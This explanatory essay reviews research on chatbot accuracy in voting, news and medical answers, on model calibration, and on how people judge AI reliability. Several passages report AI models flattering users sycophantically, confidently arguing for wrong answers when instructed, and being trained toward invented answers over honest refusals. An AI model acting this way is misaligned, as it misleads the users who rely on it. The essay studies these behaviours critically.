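Anyone can look up the answers to questions about how to vote, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put such questions to six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers ten American states in English and Spanish. For each state, the researchers asked each model 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims, in both languages, for a total of 2,400 answers.

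For the ordinary questions in English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. The researchers combine the last two groups and conclude that 12% of answers could seriously mislead a voter. But they also classed an answer as incomplete when its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. By that definition, more than a quarter of the answers carried some risk.

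Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a signature that officials could not verify. For 2026 the limit is five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old rule. After an election on Tuesday, November 3, a voter who believed them would think she had until the following Tuesday, but the deadline would be Sunday.

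The chatbots' answers also depended on how a question was phrased. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identifier but can count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who didn't know about the rule would have to. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the identifier, and 4 of the 9 explained the alternative.

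Reliability varied widely by chatbot and language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini to 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. The overall figure fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, where Meta's Muse Spark scored 38%. The same level of trust in "AI chatbots" could therefore be justified for one person and far too high for another, depending on which chatbot they use and in which language.

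Chatbots did better with the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and endorsing it in about 1%. They had more trouble where fact-checkers had less to refute, and five of the six chatbots failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. However, these were single questions without follow-ups, and a chatbot may give in to a user who keeps insisting.

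The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the results probably understate how well chatbots do nationwide. They also asked each question only once and used developer interfaces for five of the six models, which may give different answers from the consumer apps.

They had no human benchmark either. The answer key came mostly from official websites, so a perfectly maintained official site would automatically score 100%. Real sites can be out of date, and de la Fuente and colleagues urge officials to remove old pages that chatbots might find. Phoning county election offices with the same questions would show how well voters do when they ask a person instead.

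### Three audits with very different error rates

Other election audits in 2026 found anything from no errors to errors in more than a third of answers. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT's free version and Google's AI search on basic questions, such as how to register and who is running. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors in 2025, but neither made any in follow-up tests in three of the original six states in 2026. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

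| Audit in 2026 | Questions | Share of answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop, on States United | Basic voting information, three states | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Detailed voting rules, ten states, in English | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Elections, as part of a test on news | Nearly 36% |

The audits used different chatbots and definitions of an error, but much of the variation in their results probably comes from the questions. Instructions for registering are on a single official page, while an exception to a deadline may depend on a new law. An answer about a campaign may contain a dozen claims, any of which can be wrong.

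An error count also misses what an answer leaves out. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, often omitting those from smaller parties. Even if every name it gave was correct, a voter would not know all her options. Only 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers and 55.6% of Google's mentioned the state's election website, where she could have found the rest.

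The largest audit of chatbot answers about news in general is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. On elections, 90% of answers failed Forum AI's stricter test, which counted failures of accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

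Broadcasters have an interest in how these audits turn out, since chatbots compete with them for readers. More importantly, the journalists judged chatbots without testing their own articles the same way. The audits justify checking a chatbot's news answer against the original report, but they can't show how much more accurate the original is.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

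The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster in a few families of questions, which the model gets wrong repeatedly, while it gets most families right every time. Asking again will therefore expose some errors but miss others.

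People scored lower on this test than the headline about "easy" questions suggests. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and they were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the models also answered the variants. The selection of questions also affected both sides' scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved and that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong. Before the filter based on people's answers, people scored 80.3%.

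The 86% has no human counterpart because no person answered 16 times. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time would also get 16 answers in a row right much less often than that, unless their mistakes clustered heavily too. The result is better read as a warning to anyone who relies on a chatbot for the same job every day than as evidence that people are more dependable.

Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual tasks than with text. People who trust a chatbot because it answers written questions well may not realise that it is weaker at reading a picture, such as a photo of a form or chart.

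### Does a chatbot's confidence mean anything?

Mistakes would do less harm if chatbots sounded unsure when they were likely to be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. Their accuracy scores are the same, but if only one expresses doubt mainly about its wrong answers, only that model's users know which answers to check.

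In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by nine points on average. This is the calibration gap from the first section, with the model's confidence in place of the user's trust.

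The average depends on how hard the questions are, which the researchers examined with a test called LifeEval. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. They calculated the true probability from official American life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, compared with a true figure of 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, the average estimate was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

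The models were therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. Their confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by less than their accuracy did. A chatbot's expressions of doubt are more informative than its confidence about something difficult.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated. On LifeEval, the five in the study averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six other models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's may do better. But guessing lifespans is an unusual task with a visible clue to its difficulty, whereas the wording of a question about Arizona's signature deadline doesn't indicate that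 the law has changed.

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this training. They sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between the band's confidence and accuracy)

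For the larger of two Llama models, training raised accuracy from 74% to 79%, but calibration error (the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 10.9 points.

The same researchers showed the six models identical answers, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how confidence was measured. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is asking it to judge its own reply, so a yes is weak evidence that the reply is correct. Anyone can download these models, and some are quite small, so the size of the effect may differ in the leading commercial chatbots.

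Providers could publish calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most users never see a confidence percentage. They judge confidence by tone, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers to voting questions when the correct answer was "it depends".

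### What an answer key leaves out

Accuracy tests suit chatbots because chatbots mostly provide information. Officials also make decisions, which can't be scored against an answer key. When an election official accepts a signature, her decision makes the ballot count unless a court overrules her. A chatbot has no authority to make that decision, though it can explain the rule and even predict what she will decide.

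A politician's choice between constituents who want different things can't be scored against an answer key either. Voters judge that choice at the next election, much as a congregation can hold its pastor to account.

Researchers could still test a politician's claims about unemployment and a priest's account of his church's teaching the same way they test a chatbot's answers. But if the chatbot scored higher, that would not show that people are wrong to trust their mayor or priest more.

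### Where more trust would be warranted

In the AP-NORC poll, 41% of Americans said chatbots' results are rarely or never based on factual information. Every audit above shows that this view is too pessimistic. Even in Forum AI's test, about 64% of answers on elections contained no factual error, and in the voting audit 88% of English answers were neither outdated nor inaccurate. People who think chatbots are rarely right would do better to trust them more on ordinary factual questions, especially in English and on subjects that don't change from month to month.

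In medicine, the case for trusting chatbots more is strongest when they are given complete information. A patient who types in a full report and asks what it means, or wants a second opinion to discuss with her doctor, is using a chatbot in roughly the way the successful tests did. Only 18% of Americans who get health information from chatbots rate it as extremely or very accurate. That share looks low for this kind of use, but it may be about right for someone who describes a new pain in a few words. Deciding not to see a doctor based on the answer to such a description would be risky.

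Election deadlines are worth checking against an official source even if the chatbot is usually right, because the check takes a minute and a missed deadline can't be undone. Answers that cite no source deserve the least trust. In the voting audit, only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. But citing official sources didn't guarantee a better answer. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet the two models were almost equally accurate.

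## Can people tell when a chatbot is right?

Users don't have the answer key that the tests in the previous section used, so they have to judge each answer by its wording and by what they already know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this and compared their judgments with a signal inside the model that users never see.

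For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 American participants saw only the question and the model's written reply, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5 (released in 2022), PaLM 2 (2023) or a small version of GPT-4o (2024).

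Steyvers and colleagues found that users' confidence matched the accuracy of answers less well than the model's internal confidence did, a difference they call the calibration gap. Users mostly overestimated accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 29 points, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others. But the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot being right more often would overestimate its accuracy on these questions for that reason alone.

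The study also found a discrimination gap, meaning that users were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Users' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached users.

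Longer explanations did not close this gap. The researchers varied the length of the reply for 179 of the participants. With GPT-3.5, the replies were long explanations (a median of 115 words), short ones (34 words) or bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants were more confident in longer replies but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is no reliable difference.

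Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. Length is a poor sign because the model chose its answer first and then wrote text to go with it. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The same process can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

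### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Using four doctors' judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They ran three experiments with 100 lay people each. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or AI wrote an answer, and were right about half the time. In another, they rated answers without knowing the source.

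| Answer | Share calling it valid | Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The small lead in the table could be chance.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as low accuracy if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so many of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable rather than false. The doctors who rated them also knew they came from AI. Other doctors, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have deserved about as much trust as the doctors' answers. Participants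 also found the doctors' replies harder to understand, which probably lowered the ratings they gave those replies.

People did much better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 pieces of chatbot advice to 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The advice covered chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in children, and ten of the 15 pieces were accurate. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate piece was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Age, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference.

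The average combines very different results for different problems. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted it about a headache with visual disturbance, and another 23% were neutral about it. Most adults know something about heartburn, but few have had reason to learn what a visual disturbance might mean.

The survey probably made the task easier than in everyday life. Participants saw three answers to each problem, in the same order, so they could compare a bad answer with the others. Denecke and Gabarron also classified the advice themselves, without a clinician checking it. An AI had written the inaccurate advice on request, so some of it may have been more obviously wrong than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

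### Invented answers and refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a wider range of subjects. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write both a correct and an invented answer to each of 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The two answers had a similar format, so readers could not rely on presentation. In February 2026, 599 Americans each rated the replies to 18 questions. For some participants, these included refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer.

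Participants rated correct answers about 0.8 points higher for accuracy than invented ones on a five-point scale. Each participant saw equal numbers of both and the overall average was 3.5, so correct answers must have averaged about 3.9 and invented ones about 3.1. People clearly noticed a difference, but 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so they were closer to unsure about the invented answers than to rejecting them.

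They also found invented answers more satisfying than refusals. Average satisfaction with refusals ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5, depending on how often the AI refused and whether it gave a reason. Correct and invented answers together scored almost two points higher. Someone who asks a question wants an answer, and even a doubtful one gives her something to work with. But a provider that measures satisfaction would see invented answers score higher than honest refusals.

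Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that refused some questions as no more accurate than those of one that never refused. Refusing could in principle earn a chatbot more trust for the answers it does give, as a doctor earns trust by saying when a problem is outside her field. People who strongly dislike uncertainty were worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. Their ratings of the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerate uncertainty well.

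### With a search engine within reach

Participants in most of these experiments could only read the answer and judge it, whereas at home they could look it up. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

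Many participants still relied on wrong answers. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if trust led them to accept right and wrong answers alike. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported less trust because they had just noticed the chatbot make a mistake. Participants who knew more about chatbots and AI did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

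Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing, and neither habit requires telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, although checking everything can at least expose mistakes.

Checking did not always help, and visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not predict a better score. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, they asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot sometimes suggested French Guiana, which is part of France. A reader who finds French Guiana at the top of a list could easily take that as confirmation. Searching should be more useful for a question with a clear answer on an official page.

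### Explanations for wrong answers

A chatbot's answer often comes with an explanation, and reasoning models may also show a "reasoning trace", the text they produce while working on the problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

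| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |

A fifth group saw arguments on both sides, which a later section covers as a possible remedy.

Palod and colleagues found that participants accepted about half of the wrong answers in every group, even though they had money at stake. This finding is firmer than their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support that conclusion for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, and the increase of four points is well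 within chance when each figure rests on about 100 judgments.

Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of these answers, and only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they were more careful, accepting 36% of answers and judging 67% correctly.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

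People who use the same chatbot for months might learn how far to trust it, even if they can't tell whether a particular answer is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

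In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth and last question, 95% of students whose adviser had been right on the first four adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

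A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random. The last question was now one that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the adviser and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the shares were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

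Feedback therefore taught students how reliable the adviser was on average (calibration), but not how to recognise a wrong answer. An adviser with a perfect record could persuade two-thirds of them to give up a correct answer they knew, partly because of that record. The same could happen with a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, since its users have learned from experience to stop checking.

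These advisers were instructed to mislead, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. They do show that users have little protection when a chatbot misleads them. Even with feedback, students could not tell why an adviser had been wrong. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that it had been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

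### Why trust departs from reliability

Most causes of overtrust are features that make an answer pleasant or easy to read. In the medical experiment, participants found GPT-3's answers, including the low-accuracy ones, easier to understand than the doctors'. Clear writing used to be modest evidence of knowledge, because a person who writes clearly about kidney disease has usually studied it. A language model writes fluently about everything, so its fluency is almost no evidence that it is right.

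The evidence on confident tone is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that replies beginning with "I am not sure" lowered users' confidence considerably. Denecke and Gabarron found that tentative wording made little difference, and that participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. One possible reason is that people notice an explicit admission of doubt but overlook softer words such as "might", so even a chatbot that hedges in almost every sentence could sound confident to them.

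Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by having the model rewrite the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. But they rated even the neutral version as fairly warm (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so a cold chatbot might have produced a larger difference.

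Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to guard against because it makes a reasonable test of an adviser misleading. Someone who can't look up the answers can still check how often an adviser agrees with her on things she thinks she knows. As an invented example, suppose she is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. An honest adviser who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, will agree with her 66% of the time. A sycophant that always agrees with her will be right only 70% of the time, but by this test she would judge it the better adviser.

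This may also help explain why students learned so little without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned how good an adviser was without being told the answers, partly from how confidently it agreed with them. In the new experiments, the AI agreed with each student on exactly half of the first four questions, which removed that clue. Users of an honest chatbot might therefore learn somewhat more than these students did, but a sycophantic chatbot's agreement would mislead its users.

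Direct evidence that flattery makes AI more persuasive is only suggestive. In the same experiments, when the AI's opening message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, so flattery isn't essential to persuasion.

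Training may encourage several of these features. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this favours the long, convincing explanations people tend to prefer. The preference for invented answers over refusals would similarly encourage models to invent answers rather than refuse. If raters can't tell which answer is right, they will choose based on other qualities they like, and the model will be trained to produce those qualities.

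### Rejecting right answers

Undertrust, or rejecting correct advice, gets less attention, partly because its effects are often less dramatic. A patient who ignores good advice may simply stay ill a little longer. Yet undertrust appears in nearly every experiment here. Participants in the exam study rejected 40% of the right answers when they were given no explanation. In the health survey, respondents rated accurate advice as inaccurate 14% of the time, and 30% of the time for one piece of advice about a child's fever. For a parent, rejecting correct advice about a fever could be as serious a mistake as accepting wrong advice.

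Psychologists were studying this problem before chatbots became popular. Jones and colleagues trace the term "algorithm aversion" to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people sometimes trust computers less than they rationally should, and "algorithm appreciation" to Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people trust them too much in other circumstances. Denecke and Gabarron describe research connecting the two, in which people often rely too heavily on algorithms for objective or unfamiliar tasks but may quickly come to distrust them after noticing an error.

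Giving up on a chatbot after one mistake can be an overreaction. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time gets about one in every 20 answers wrong, so users should expect some mistakes even from a good source. They are also most likely to notice mistakes on subjects they know well, where they need the chatbot least.

Knowing that an answer comes from AI can also lower people's trust in it when it is accurate. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers less when a label attributed them to AI than when it attributed them to a doctor. The labels had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. Doctors who knew which answers came from AI also rated them well below doctors' answers, while those who didn't know saw no significant difference.

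Some people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, which got half of them wrong. Checking only took them extra time, but overruling a chatbot without better information can make people less accurate. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model had been right in 39%. The model was right about half the time overall, so participants had overruled answers that were more likely than usual to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to improve on them.

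Distrust may be more than a lack of trust. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave 385 people in the UK AI health advice and asked about their reactions. The answers fitted a model with two related factors, trust and distrust. This model better describes someone who expects the advice to help but is uneasy about following it. A single scale from low to high would place that person in the middle, with people who have no opinion.

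### How well people discriminate, and when they fail

Several of these experiments provide enough data to repeat the first section's calculation, in which Ada, who could not tell right answers from wrong ones, scored 0 points and Ben scored 87.5.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron, common health problems | 75.2% | 22.6% | 52.6 |
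| Palod and colleagues, exam problems with a reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Jones and colleagues, AI advisers who disagreed with the participant | 81% | 71% | 10 |
| Shekar and colleagues, high-accuracy and low-accuracy medical answers | 95% | 87% | 8 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems with the answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |

The figure for Jones and colleagues combines conversations from all four experiments in which participants could not infer the answer from the adviser's record. Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but their result is equivalent to a difference of about 18 to 20 points. Most of these scores are much closer to Ada's than to Ben's. The exception is the health survey, where the problems were familiar and participants could compare several answers.

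Prior knowledge seems to matter most in judging whether a chatbot is right. In the exam study, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they knew the solution, but 47% of the time, no better than guessing, when they said they could not solve the problem. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who were 50% confident in their own answer gave it up about equally often whether the AI was right (83%) or wrong (82%). Among those who were 90% confident, the estimates were 77% and 60%. Confidence helped mainly by making people who were right harder to mislead.

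The adviser's skill at arguing may matter too. In the fourth experiment, with 386 people recruited online, some participants talked to another person instead of GPT-5. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but that difference could be due to chance. People often struggle to defend something false, and a listener can notice. GPT-5 rarely showed signs of struggling, and it never conceded the argument in 702 conversations.

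## What brings trust closer to reliability?

Most people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In the survey, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply when asked whether they check its answers, 75% said they do so at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do.

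Many people check AI answers when the subject is important or when a mistake would embarrass them. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which catches absurd mistakes but not plausible ones. People who don't check said they use AI only for unimportant things, it had earned their trust, or they use it to save time. One respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

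Records of what people do show less checking than polls suggest. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people were given links to sources in four of eight tasks, and 189 of them never opened one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users opened its references about 12% of the time, the highest rate for any system in the study, yet satisfaction was high. People in experiments may check less because they have little at stake, and someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully tell a pollster that she checks "sometimes".

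Almost everyone who uses AI regularly checks some of its answers but not others. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, and only 39 said they never check its answers and 14 said they always do. A good remedy would therefore direct their checking towards wrong answers. A remedy that only made people more suspicious of everything would also lead them to reject right answers.

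### Disclaimers and warnings

The easiest remedy to add is a one-line disclaimer under every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and could change their answers.

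One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a reminder to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words with the highest model uncertainty. The last group got advice that pointed towards an answer but left them to work it out. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference in points |
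|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed less of the wrong advice with each remedy, but with highlighting and implicit answers they also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice that they followed. Only the disclaimer clearly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions.

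Nothing clearly brought trust closer to reliability for the jars. Leaving the answer implicit mostly lowered trust in both helpful and unhelpful advice. Participants were less likely to move towards helpful advice (67%, compared with 91% for advice alone) and towards unhelpful advice (57%, compared with 85%).

The disclaimer's success is hard to explain, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and did not indicate which ones were wrong. It could have helped only by making people think harder. The result may also have been luck, since the researchers made 12 comparisons of appropriate reliance and chance could easily produce one result this strong. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent message.

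Other evidence for general warnings is weak. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to the chatbots that airlines, hospitals and employers offer to the public or their staff. In one trial they cite, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

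Blanchard and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing between scepticism, verification and reliance. A customer may suspect that an airline's chatbot is wrong about refunds, fail to find the rule on the airline's website, and follow the chatbot anyway. The airline may also advertise its chatbot as dependable, which works against its disclaimer.

Specific warnings look more promising. The review cites an experiment across three domains in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of information and disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

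### Showing the model's uncertainty

A model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than users do. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of each answer to the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. None of the three uncertainty displays made participants' final answers more accurate.

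Shading words to show uncertainty made participants agree with the AI more often. They agreed with 89% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% when they saw no uncertainty information. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 31 points, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, similar highlighting seemed to make people follow the AI less.

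The shading can mislead readers because it shows how probable the model rated each word, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model might give "doctor" and "physician" similar probabilities when either would be correct, then give a high probability to the wrong dose. A reader who checks only the shaded words would miss the dangerous mistake.

Scores for each step had a different drawback. Participants who saw them opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But this meant replacing an outside check with the model's own estimates, and models are often overconfident.

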